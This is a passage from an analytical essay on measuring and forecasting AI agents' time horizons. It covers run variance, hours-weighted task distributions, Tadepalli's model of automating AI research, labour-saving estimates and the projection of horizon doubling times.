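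Even with 500 tasks, detecting small differences between agents takes many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that it takes about nine runs to detect a two-point improvement and 36 to detect a one-point improvement. Detecting a difference half as large therefore takes four times as many runs, consistent with the square-root rule.

### Stable curves and uncertain tasks

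A success curve can be stable and still predict single results poorly, because it describes averages at each task length. How well it predicts depends on the range of lengths. For an agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.86, a simple rule is to predict success on every task shorter than two hours and failure on every longer one. If task lengths were spread evenly on a log scale from one second to 30 hours, this rule would be right 87% of the time. Most of its correct predictions would be about very short tasks, which the agent nearly always completes. On tasks between one and four hours, it would be right 57% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

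For tasks near the horizon, the agent's own record is far more informative. In the GPT-5 example, one earlier run correctly predicts the next five times in six. The average success rate over 200 tasks of one to four hours would have a standard error of only 3.5 percentage points. A suite with that many tasks near the horizon could therefore estimate the horizon fairly well, even if length barely helped predict which two-hour tasks the agent would complete. METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range, which gives a standard error of 13 points.

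Task length may predict success even less well outside software. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers give over 60,000 ratings of AI models' answers to more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of occupational tasks. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. The success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long. Under METR's curve with a slope of 0.86, the same increase in length would lower success from 50% to 12%. In roughly half of the job families, Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of length from zero. The kind of work mattered more, with average success ranging from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair.

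The data may explain part of the difference. The workers reported task times themselves, and random error in those times would flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues also kept only tasks on which an AI model had been judged likely to save time, which leaves out many that models can't do. But their average success rates are precise, even though task length hardly helps to predict whether any single answer succeeds.

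A flat curve also makes the horizon sensitive to small changes in success. With the slope Mertens and colleagues found, raising success from 60% to 65% at every length makes the horizon six times as long. With METR's slope, it makes the horizon only 28% longer. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the horizon at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, but each doubling adds only about two percentage points of success.

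### Price and success on SWE-Lancer

According to a January 2026 note by METR, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs. METR calls price a reasonable stand-in for an engineer's hours and says the reason for the result is unknown.

Randomness in single results can't explain this by itself, because averaging removes it. Suppose the hours the jobs take are lognormal with a σ of 1.5, and the agent's horizon is at the median. If price measured hours exactly, an agent with a slope of 0.86 would complete 71% of the cheaper half of jobs and 29% of the more expensive half. If hours explained only a tenth of the variation in the logarithm of price, the agent would still complete 56% and 44%. A benchmark of 1,000 jobs would clearly show that 12-point difference.

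So either price is an extremely poor measure of hours, or hours matter much less for these jobs than for METR's tasks. Both are plausible. A client may pay more because a job is urgent, and a quick fix to important software can be worth a lot. Hours may matter less because the jobs differ in the skills they need. METR has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than on software tasks, partly because models perceive screens poorly. An agent could therefore fail a cheap job that depends on a web page's appearance but complete an expensive one that only requires code.

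METR measured or estimated the hours directly, so the missing correlation does not undermine its curve, but it does limit the curve's use elsewhere. An agent's success rate on last year's freelance jobs could predict its average on similar jobs this year, but a horizon measured in dollars would be meaningless.

### Which forecast a decision needs

Averages suit decisions that depend only on a total. A company that has people redo the tasks an agent fails can plan its staffing from the expected number of failures, but it may need a large allowance for errors the tasks share. If 100 tasks each have an even chance of success and are independent, the number of successes has a standard deviation of five. If there are instead ten tasks of each of ten kinds, and the agent can do either all or none of each kind, the standard deviation is about 16.

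If the company cares about hours instead of tasks, the heavy tail matters again because longer tasks get more weight. For the seven tasks used earlier, which run from six minutes to ten hours, an hours-weighted success rate is only as precise as an ordinary success rate over 2.6 tasks.

A manager who promises a finish date for a single project needs a high percentile of its possible durations. A project with a median of ten weeks and a σ of 1 has a mean of 16.5 weeks and a 31% chance of taking longer than that. For a 90% chance of finishing on time, the manager would have to promise 36 weeks. If the company has many independent projects and can move staff between them, budgeting the mean for each is enough.

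Whether to give an agent a particular task depends on its chance of success on that task and how much harm a failure would do. A company that produces the same kind of report every month should test the agent on several past reports. If the agent fails on all of them or succeeds on all of them, an average success rate of 50% across different tasks is a poor guide to how it will do on the next report.

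Average success rates are also misleading for deciding how often an agent should retry. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives a simple example in which half of the tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have a 10% chance, so the average is 50%. If every task had a 50% chance, retrying each failed task once would raise completion to 75%. In the example, it would raise completion only to 59%, because nine in ten of the failures are tasks with a 10% chance.

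Huang then examined four recorded runs of one coding agent on each of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The retry policy stops at a verified success and otherwise starts again without information from the failed attempt. The agent completed 59.7% of tasks with one attempt and 70.0% with up to four. If every attempt had independently had a 59.7% chance of success, four attempts would have completed 97% of tasks. The average cost per completed task rose from $0.70 with one attempt to $1.32 with up to four, but each additional completion cost $3.02 on the second attempt, $6.96 on the third and $10.14 on the fourth. A company that values a completed task at $5 should therefore stop after two attempts, even though the average cost with up to four is well below $5.

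## From a longer horizon to a larger share of the work

Success rates usually measure the share of tasks completed, but a company pays for hours of work. Converting a time horizon into a share of working hours requires an assumption about tasks longer than almost any that METR has timed.

### Tasks and hours

Suppose a company's task lengths are lognormal, with a median of one hour and a σ of 1.5, about the value for CESAW. Suppose also that an agent completes every task up to its horizon and none beyond it. An agent with a one-hour horizon then completes 50% of the tasks, but those tasks make up only 7% of the total hours.

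If *m* is the median length, *h* the horizon and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, the two shares are

share of tasks = Φ(ln(h/m)/σ)

share of hours = Φ(ln(h/m)/σ − σ)

Weighting by hours multiplies the median by exp(σ²), which is 9.5 here. Half of the hours are therefore in tasks longer than 9.5 hours, although only 7% of tasks are that long.

| Horizon | Share of tasks | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|
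| 1 hour | 50% | 7% |
| 2 hours | 68% | 15% |
| 4 hours | 82% | 28% |
| 8 hours | 92% | 45% |
| 16 hours | 97% | 64% |
| 32 hours | 99% | 79% |

Increasing the time horizon from one hour to two adds 18 percentage points to the share of tasks and 8 points to the share of hours. Increasing it from eight hours to 16 adds only 5 points to the share of tasks but 18 points to the share of hours. Someone who counted only tasks would therefore underestimate the importance of later progress.

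Nguyen and Fithian found that increasing AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. In this example, the easier step adds about 2.5% of the hours and the harder one adds 31%.

Hours are just as concentrated outside software. *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document. Experts reported how long each task takes in their own work, and reviewers corrected the times. The median is four hours, the mean is 8.6 hours, and three quarters of the tasks take eight hours or less. The mean and quartiles imply that the shorter half of the tasks account for at most 17% of the hours, and the longest quarter for at least 59%. A single task of 605 hours accounts for 5% of the total.

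A benchmark lists each task once, but people repeat many tasks every day. A ten-minute task done 20 times a week takes more time than a three-hour task done once. Hatgis-Kessell and Aguirre (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, therefore multiplied the time each task takes by how often people do it, and used the resulting shares of working time to measure how exposed US occupations are to AI. Compared with counting tasks, this method lowered the measured exposure of most occupations but raised it for the most exposed ones. It also replaced 11 of the 25 occupations widely reported as most exposed, with analytical jobs replacing clerical ones near the top.

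### Tadepalli's model

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses hours-weighted task lengths to estimate how quickly AI is taking over AI research. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, wants to know whether AI could speed up its own development enough to cause a "software-driven intelligence explosion", in which AI progress keeps accelerating without more computing hardware or human researchers.

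Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the automated share from the time horizon. The inference starts by giving each task a length, the time a human expert needs for it. At any moment AI can do every task up to the horizon and no longer task. Each task counts in proportion to its hours, so the automated share is the share of hours in tasks within the horizon. Finally, above some length h₀, the hours-weighted distribution follows a power law with tail index *k*. (This *k* has nothing to do with the *k* of the Weibull curves.) If R₀ is the share of hours in tasks longer than h₀, the share left to people is

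remaining share = R₀ × (h/h₀)^−k

Taking logarithms shows that the remaining share shrinks at *k* times the growth rate of the horizon, so when the horizon grows by 1%, the remaining share falls by about *k*%. Tadepalli's main estimate of *k* is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon leaves 2^−1.31, or 40%, of the remaining work to people. After four doublings, they would have less than 3% of the work they had at the start.

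The index *k* weights tasks by their hours. If the number of tasks longer than *x* falls as x^−α, the total hours in those tasks fall more slowly, as x^−(α − 1), because the remaining tasks are longer. A *k* of 1.31 therefore corresponds to an index of 2.31 when each task counts once, a lighter tail than the 1.3 that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to cost overruns. If the index is 1 or less when each task counts once, the mean length is infinite and no finite horizon covers any fixed share of the hours.

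### The estimates of *k*

Tadepalli used the 96 tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench that METR's baseliners had completed for the main estimate. This leaves out the very short tasks and every task whose length is only an expert's estimate. Half of the 96 tasks take 24 minutes or less, and three quarters take less than 1.3 hours. Only 15 take more than four hours, but they account for 74% of the total hours. Tasks longer than eight hours account for 37%.

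The estimate of *k* is a version of the maximum likelihood formula for a power law, with each task weighted by its length:

k = Σ xᵢ / Σ xᵢ ln(xᵢ/h₀)

Both sums cover only tasks longer than h₀. In the earlier example, the five tasks above eight hours lasted 9, 11, 15, 24 and 60 hours. The weighted formula gives a *k* of 0.74, and the 60-hour task accounts for three quarters of the sum in the denominator. The unweighted formula gave 1.20, which implies a *k* of 0.20. With a true power law and plenty of data, the two methods would agree. In small samples the weighted estimate tends to be too high, because the rare tasks that should carry the most weight are usually missing.

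Tadepalli compared the result with METR's trial of AI coding tools. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers worked on 246 bugs, features and other issues from projects they knew well. The issues took two hours on average.

| Tasks longer than | *k*, METR's tasks | *k*, developer trial |
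|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.52 (27 tasks) | 0.86 (148 issues) |
| 2 hours | 0.73 (19 tasks) | 1.25 (68 issues) |
| 4 hours | 1.31 (15 tasks) | 1.87 (21 issues) |

Tadepalli chose four hours as the main threshold because it is well above most of the tasks but below the eight-hour limit in RE-Bench. The lowest plausible value of *k* is 0.52, for METR's tasks above one hour, and the highest is 1.87, for the developers' issues above four hours. Across that range, doubling the horizon automates between 30% and 73% of the remaining work.

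### What the estimates measure

Under a single power law, *k* would be about the same at every threshold. In both datasets it more than doubles between the one-hour and four-hour thresholds. Under a lognormal, *k* would also rise, but more slowly. For a lognormal with a median of one hour and a σ of 1.5, the same formula would give 0.41, 0.51 and 0.64 at the three thresholds.

A cut-off at 18.5 hours, the time taken by the longest of the 96 tasks, explains the rise much better. Above one hour, the baselined tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, like the suite as a whole. Eight took between one and two hours, four between two and four, and 15 between four and 18.5, a range of slightly more than two doublings. If the spread were perfectly even and stopped at 18.5 hours, the formula would give 0.48, 0.67 and 1.05, close to the fitted values of 0.52, 0.73 and 1.31. The estimates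 may therefore reflect little more than how METR chose its tasks and the length of the longest task for which it has a human time.

The suite does include the missing long tasks, but 26 of those rated at eight hours or more have only estimated lengths, so Tadepalli had to drop them. Tadepalli acknowledges that dropping them cuts off the tail. Even the fitted power law implies that tasks longer than 18.5 hours account for 10% of all the hours, and the sample has no tasks that long.

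Comparing the weighted and unweighted estimates gives the same impression. The unweighted estimate should be higher by 1, but above four hours it is higher by only 0.43 for METR's tasks (1.74 against 1.31) and 0.26 for the developers' issues (2.13 against 1.87). Subtracting 1 from the unweighted estimates would give a *k* of 0.74 for METR's tasks and 1.13 for the developers' issues, both much heavier tails than the weighted estimates suggest.

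The trial's tail is short by design, because Becker and colleagues asked developers to choose issues that would take at most two hours, or to split longer ones. Many issues took longer anyway. The developers expected 9% of their hours to go to issues of more than four hours, but the actual figure was 32%. They expected no issue to take more than six hours, but the longest took ten. So the index of 1.87 mostly reflects how far issues overran when they were expected to be short, and it gives very little information about the long pieces of work that developers had split or left out.

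GDPval supports the main estimate less than its index of 1.34 suggests, because Tadepalli had only summary figures for it and could not weight the tasks by hours. The comparable *k* is one lower, at 0.34, so each doubling of the horizon would automate only 21% of the remaining work. This estimate is also fragile, because it depends on two numbers, the 75th percentile of eight hours and the maximum of 605. If the longest task had taken half as long, *k* would have been 0.60. As a partial check, a power law above eight hours produces GDPval's mean of 8.6 hours only if *k* is between about 0.4 and 0.6. Most GDPval tasks are far from AI research, but it is the only one of the three datasets in which very long tasks had a reasonable chance of appearing.

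### What is left at a one-month horizon

The choice of tail has little effect at shorter horizons but a very large effect at longer ones. In METR's baselined tasks, 74% of the hours are in tasks longer than four hours. The table starts from that share and shows how much would remain beyond longer horizons. The narrower lognormal also matches the 37% of hours in tasks longer than eight hours. The wider one uses the σ of 1.5 found for CESAW and matches only the four-hour share.

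| Tail of the hours-weighted distribution | Left at 16 hours | Left at 40 hours | Left at 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, *k* = 0.52 | 36% | 22% | 11% |
| Power law, *k* = 1.31 | 12% | 4% | 0.6% |
| Power law, *k* = 1.87 | 6% | 1% | 0.07% |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.71 | 10% | 0.5% | 0.0002% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.5 | 39% | 19% | 3% |

At 16 hours, the narrow lognormal and the power law with a *k* of 1.31 leave nearly the same amount of work. At 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, the power law leaves more than 2,000 times as much. No task in the sample is long enough to show which is right.

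In a laboratory whose research takes 1,000 people, a one-month horizon would leave enough work for 106 of them if *k* is 0.52 and for about six if *k* is 1.31. Under the narrow lognormal, it would leave about four hours of work a year for one person. The remaining work also limits how much research could speed up. If people have to do that work and every part of the research must grow in step, moving all 1,000 people to it could raise output at most ninefold with a *k* of 0.52, 180-fold with a *k* of 1.31, and nearly 500,000-fold with the narrow lognormal. The last figure is a good reason not to extend a curve fitted at four and eight hours to a month.

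The width of a lognormal can matter more than whether the tail is lognormal. At 167 hours, the wide lognormal leaves almost six times as much work as the power law with a *k* of 1.31, so a forecaster who chose a lognormal over the power law could estimate more remaining work.

### Replacing the sharp threshold

All of these figures are calculated as if an agent never fails within its horizon, but real success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) on the company's own research tasks. In October 2026 agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. If success instead stopped at a sharp threshold, an agent that completed any of the longer tasks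 would complete all of the shorter ones.

The kind of task mattered even more than these differences in length. OpenAI's estimates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Tadepalli justifies the threshold with Ord's constant-hazard model, in which an agent achieves a given reliability on tasks up to a certain length and falls short of it on longer ones. The choice of reliability affects the level of the automated share but not its growth rate, because 50% and 80% horizons have grown equally fast. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon and *k* is 1.31, eight times as much work lies beyond the 80% horizon as beyond the 50% horizon.

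A gradual curve also changes the growth rate. Suppose agents attempt all the work and people redo the tasks they fail. The share left to people is then the average failure rate across all hours of work:

remaining share = ∫ f(t) × (1 − S(t)) dt

Here *f* is the hours-weighted density of task lengths and *S* is the success curve. For METR's curve, the failure rate on tasks much shorter than the horizon is close to (t/h)^β. In the long run, the remaining share therefore can't shrink faster than h^−β, however thin the tail of task lengths is. The effective index is the smaller of *k* and β. With a *k* of 1.31 and a β of 0.86, the share of the remaining work automated by each doubling of the horizon would tend towards 45%, instead of the 60% implied by *k* alone. With a β of 0.6, about the value for Claude Opus 4.6, it would tend towards 34%.

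The next table shows the share of the work left to people at a 167-hour horizon under three success curves. For the power laws, it counts the hours in tasks shorter than four hours as if they were all in two-hour tasks, which makes little difference.

| Tail of the hours-weighted distribution | Sharp threshold | Constant hazard | METR's curve, β = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, *k* = 0.52 | 11% | 15% | 17% |
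| Power law, *k* = 1.31 | 0.6% | 4% | 7% |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.71 | 0.0002% | 3% | 7% |

The amount of work remaining, which varied widely between tails under a sharp threshold, varies by less than a factor of three under METR's curve. Most of the remaining work in the last two rows comes from ordinary tasks that the agent happens to fail. With a one-month horizon and a β of 0.86, it would still fail about 7% of eight-hour tasks. Unless agents become much more reliable on tasks well within their horizons, knowing the exact shape of the tail would improve the estimate only slightly.

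This result depends on how often agents fail tasks well within their horizons. If METR's curve is too flat, the true figures are closer to those for a sharp threshold. But the curve could be flatter for other kinds of work. Mertens and colleagues found only a weak effect of length for text-based tasks. With an effect that weak, β would be only about 0.1, and doubling the horizon would remove at most about 8% of the failures.

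Assuming a sharp threshold rather than a gradual success curve understates how much work agents can do early on and overstates how quickly they finish the rest. In the example with a median of one hour and a σ of 1.5, an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 18% of the hours under a gradual curve with a β of 0.86, compared with 7% under a sharp threshold, because it would sometimes succeed on much longer tasks. With a horizon of 16 hours, it would complete 58% under the gradual curve and 64% under the threshold. With a horizon of 167 hours, it would complete 87% and 97%, respectively.

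Tadepalli's formula also applies only when the horizon exceeds four hours, where the power law starts. The best agents had passed that point on METR's tasks by early 2026, but they may not have passed it on OpenAI's own research. A logistic curve through the two October success rates, using the midpoint of each band on a log scale, has a slope of about 0.7 and a 50% horizon of about two hours. Naam's ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. Using METR's horizon with OpenAI's mix of work would put the company much further along the tail than its own results suggest.

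### Completed work and saved labour

Even an accurate estimate of the work that agents can complete would overstate how much labour they save. Someone has to give the agent its instructions, check the result and redo the task if it fails. *GDPval* includes a simple formula for the expected time when a person tries a model once and does the task without it if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

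*M* is the time the model takes, *R* the time an expert needs to review the result, *w* the chance that the result is better than a human expert's, and *H* the time the person needs to do the task alone. On a subset of 220 tasks, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109. GPT-5's results beat the expert's 39% of the time, and GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert. Including the time for reviewing and redoing work, a person using GPT-5 would be only 1.12 times as fast as when working alone, which saves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o's results beat the expert's 12.5% of the time, and a person using it would have been slower than when working alone.

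This calculation understates the models' usefulness in some ways. A result slightly worse than an expert's may still be usable, and graders rated many of GPT-5's losing results as acceptable. Reviewers would also get faster with practice. But the calculation overstates the models' usefulness by leaving out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses, and graders judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing results catastrophic.

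The problem is worse for long tasks if they are harder for people to check. Suppose that reviewing always takes a quarter of the time a person would need to do the task. Ignoring the agent's running time, an agent that succeeds half the time then saves a quarter of the labour, and one that succeeds less than a quarter of the time uses more labour than it saves. Under METR's curve with a β of 0.86, the agent would save labour only on tasks up to about 3.6 times its 50% horizon. The occasional successes on much longer tasks, which raised the gradual curve's coverage at short horizons, would take more labour to find than they save.

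In the developer trial, Becker and colleagues randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each issue and measured how long developers actually took. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. They used mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The latter had a measured horizon of about an hour, and about 40% of the issues took an hour or less. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and knew them very well, whereas METR's task lengths describe people new to the work. The tools are also far behind those available in late 2026, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings or future models. Even so, the trial clearly shows a case in which a horizon long enough to cover many tasks did not save any labour.

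In its note on limitations, METR warns that doubling the horizon "does not double the degree of automation". Even if an agent needs help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated, so each one will take more work to fix. Converting a horizon into a speed-up would require measuring how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking and coding when they use an agent on tasks of various lengths. Benchmark scores can't provide these times, but screen recordings or logs from programming software could.

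METR adds that an eight-hour horizon would not automate every job, partly because most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that a computer can't score. Agents did much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored their work.

The differences between METR's tasks and real jobs probably grow with task length. According to METR's note, most projects lasting months require collaboration, but none of METR's tasks involves a multi-turn conversation with a person. It is therefore unclear which kind of worker an agent with a three-year horizon could replace: one who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works alone. The amount of work left for people would be very different in these two cases, even with the same horizon and the same distribution of task lengths.

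### Why *k* hardly affects Tadepalli's conclusion

Despite the uncertainty about the tail, *k* has little effect on the answer to Tadepalli's main question. In the model, an intelligence explosion requires AI to take over research tasks quickly enough that people don't become the bottleneck. The compute AI needs for the tasks it already does must also fall quickly enough, because otherwise a fixed amount of hardware has to cover more and more tasks, and each gets less AI labour.

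Tadepalli calculates a return for each condition, which must be above 1. The return to capability is

k × s × g_h / ((1 − ε) × g_R)

The horizon's growth rate, g_h, is 1.93 a year on a log scale, so the horizon doubles every 131 days. Better software accounts for an estimated share *s* of 0.46 of this growth, and the rest comes from additional computing power, which the model holds fixed. Research staff grow at a rate g_R of 0.86 a year. The parameter ε, which measures how easily more work on one research task can make up for less on another, is 0.61. With a *k* of 1.31, the return is about 3.45.

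The return to efficiency is only 1.07 and does not depend on *k*. At the central values of the other inputs, the capability condition fails only if *k* is below 0.38. Even the lowest estimate in Tadepalli's range, 0.52, gives a return to capability of 1.4. Replacing *k* with β to allow for a gradual success curve gives a return of 2.3 if β is 0.86 and 1.6 if it is 0.6.

Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, but Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws, and the capability condition alone failed in 7%. Learning the true value of *k* would remove about 2% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 45% for the rate at which AI becomes more efficient.

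The 2% depends on the range Tadepalli chose for *k*. The value implied by GDPval, 0.34, lies outside that range and would reduce the return to capability to 0.9, so the condition would fail even at the central values of the other inputs. A lognormal would have the opposite effect because its index keeps rising with length, so under a sharp threshold, capability would eventually stop being a constraint. The conclusion that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck therefore holds if the tail is lighter, but may not hold if it is much heavier.

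Direct records of research work could replace *k*. As Tadepalli notes, in 2026 Favaro and Wright of Anthropic sorted the company's model development work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. But they published only overall shares, without the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so Tadepalli could not use their data to check the estimate from time horizons.

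## Projecting horizons forward in time

To estimate when AI will be able to do long tasks, a forecaster needs a growth rate for the time horizon. Tadepalli used a doubling time of 131 days, METR's figure for models released since 2023. METR has published other doubling times, from 89 days to about seven months, depending on which models and tasks it included.

### How the estimates have changed

METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope of that line.

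| Published | Data | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, revised later | Models since 2019, 170 tasks | 207 days (7 months) | 3.4 times |
| January 2026 | Models since 2019, 228 tasks, old results for models before 2023 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | Models since 2023, 228 tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | Models since 2024, 228 tasks | 89 days | 17 times |
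| November 2026 | Public models, with new and harder tasks | 3.6 months (110 days) | 10 times |

Kwa and colleagues saw early signs of a faster trend. OpenAI's o3 was further above their trend line than chance would easily explain, and horizons had grown about 20% faster from 2023 to 2025 than over the whole period since 2019. In January 2026, METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time among models since 2023. The 89-day estimate uses fewer models, and METR gave no interval for it.

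In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months and found horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks. Because the tasks changed, the 27-hour figure doesn't continue the earlier series, and comparing the two doesn't show whether progress slowed. Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours in February. Doubling every 3.6 months would have raised that to about 75 hours nine and a half months later, whereas a rise from 12 hours to 27 over the same period would imply a doubling time of about eight months.

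### Errors in level and errors in slope

If every listed task length is too long by the same factor *c*, the line moves up by ln *c* without changing its slope. Errors from the choice of tasks have a similar effect. Kwa and colleagues note that an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon, so they are more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon.

An error in task lengths that grows with length changes the slope. Suppose METR's lengths are right for two-hour tasks but double the true length for tasks listed at 27 hours. A measured rise from two hours to 27 is 3.8 doublings, but the true rise is to 13.5 hours, or 2.8 doublings. If the measured doubling time were 3.6 months, the true one would be 4.9 months. Giving harder tasks to stronger baseliners would have the opposite effect.

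If the estimated level of a horizon is off by some factor, the forecast date at which it reaches a given length shifts by the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of that factor.

| Error in level | Doublings | Change in date at 3.6 months | Change in date at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.3 months | 8.4 months |
| Factor of 10 | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |
| Factor of 33 | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |

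The factor of 2.3 is ErnestScribbler's estimate for an error as large as the spread between people. Kwa and colleagues used a factor of ten to argue that even a large error in the horizon's level would not change their long-run conclusion. The factor of 33 is Naam's ratio of benchmark-based horizons to those on OpenAI's own work, at an 80% success rate. The faster horizons grow, the less each of these errors shifts a forecast date.

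Going from 27 hours to 167, a month of full-time work, takes 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about nine and a half months, so a 50% horizon of one month would arrive around September 2027. Kwa and colleagues had projected mid-2028 to mid-2031. If every task length is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the September 2027 date could move to as early as April 2027 or as late as January 2028. The choice of success rate changes the date even more. The strongest model on METR's earlier chart had a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. If that ratio lasts, the 80% horizon will reach a month about nine months after the 50% horizon does.

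The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons may not stay the same on real work. Naam argues that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts implied. As a rough check, logistic curves can be drawn through OpenAI's published success rates for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours. These curves give a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months. They give an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and only 16 minutes in October, because the October curve is flatter. The 80% figures are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those in OpenAI's two groups. Still, they show that Naam could be right about the 80% horizon even if the 50% horizon on real work grows almost as fast as METR's.

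### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's success curve assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Their simpler model is

log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI model's ability, β is a slope shared by all AI models, and f converts the human time *t* into difficulty for AI. In METR's version, f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and required only that it never fall as tasks get longer. A second statistical model also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and accounts for similarities between tasks in the same family and between repeated runs.

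The fitted curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and nearly straight elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian tested both statistical models by fitting them to about four fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. Both did better than a logistic curve with a shared slope on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of the new horizon estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest AI models, the spline and the logistic curve are nearly the same.

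The flat stretch affects how to read the trend. With a shared β, the horizon grows at a rate of

growth in horizon = growth in ability / (β × steepness of f)

where growth in ability is the rise in α over time and horizons are measured on a log scale. Where f is flat, a small gain in ability carries the horizon a long way. The rise from two minutes to 30 counts as 3.9 doublings on METR's chart, but AI models needed to improve relatively little to achieve it. A doubling time fitted across that stretch therefore combines gains in ability with an accident of which tasks happened to be hard.

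METR's straight line may nevertheless reflect steady growth in ability, as measured on Nguyen and Fithian's scale, even if ability converts unevenly into hours. When they rescaled their ability estimates and plotted them on METR's chart, the estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons from their own model did.

Projecting beyond the longest tasks requires knowing f, the conversion from task length to difficulty, at lengths where nobody has measured it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that no task in the 228-task suite is longer than 30 hours. The new tasks extend the range, but there is no reason to expect the same relationship between length and difficulty for longer tasks. With steady gains in ability, the horizon would reach 167 hours in 19 months if f were twice as steep above 27 hours,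 and in less than five months if it were half as steep.

Cotra suggests that agents able to do 80-hour tasks consistently might make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others completing the parts. The curve would then flatten, perhaps completely. But Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a long project benefit from understanding the whole project. Dividing a six-month project into parts that don't require this understanding might itself take two months. Some kinds of long work may also be much easier to divide than others, so a single curve could describe neither kind well.

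### Exponential or faster

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, while in a faster-than-exponential projection each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table starts from a time horizon of 27 hours and compares a constant doubling time of 3.6 months with a trend in which the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the previous one.

| Horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker |
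|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a month of work) | 9.5 months | 8.7 months |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 22 months | 17 months |
| 20,000 hours (ten years) | 34 months | 23 months |
| Infinite | Never | 36 months |

For a one-month horizon, the choice changes the date by less than a month, much less than an error of 2.3 in level would. It matters only for horizons of a year or more. An infinite horizon would mean only that a task's length no longer made it meaningfully harder for AI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an AI that could replace a company's programmers. They write for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over its own development.

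Falling doubling times are the most obvious evidence for acceleration. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. But a single speed-up could also make doubling times fall like this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability, apparently beginning with the first reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and companies train them partly by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

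If the trend sped up only once, it should be roughly straight since 2024, and it could slow again when companies can no longer expand this kind of training so quickly. METR's latest doubling time of about 110 days is longer than its earlier estimate of 89 days for models since 2024. This is some evidence against continuous acceleration, but it is weak because the tasks also changed.

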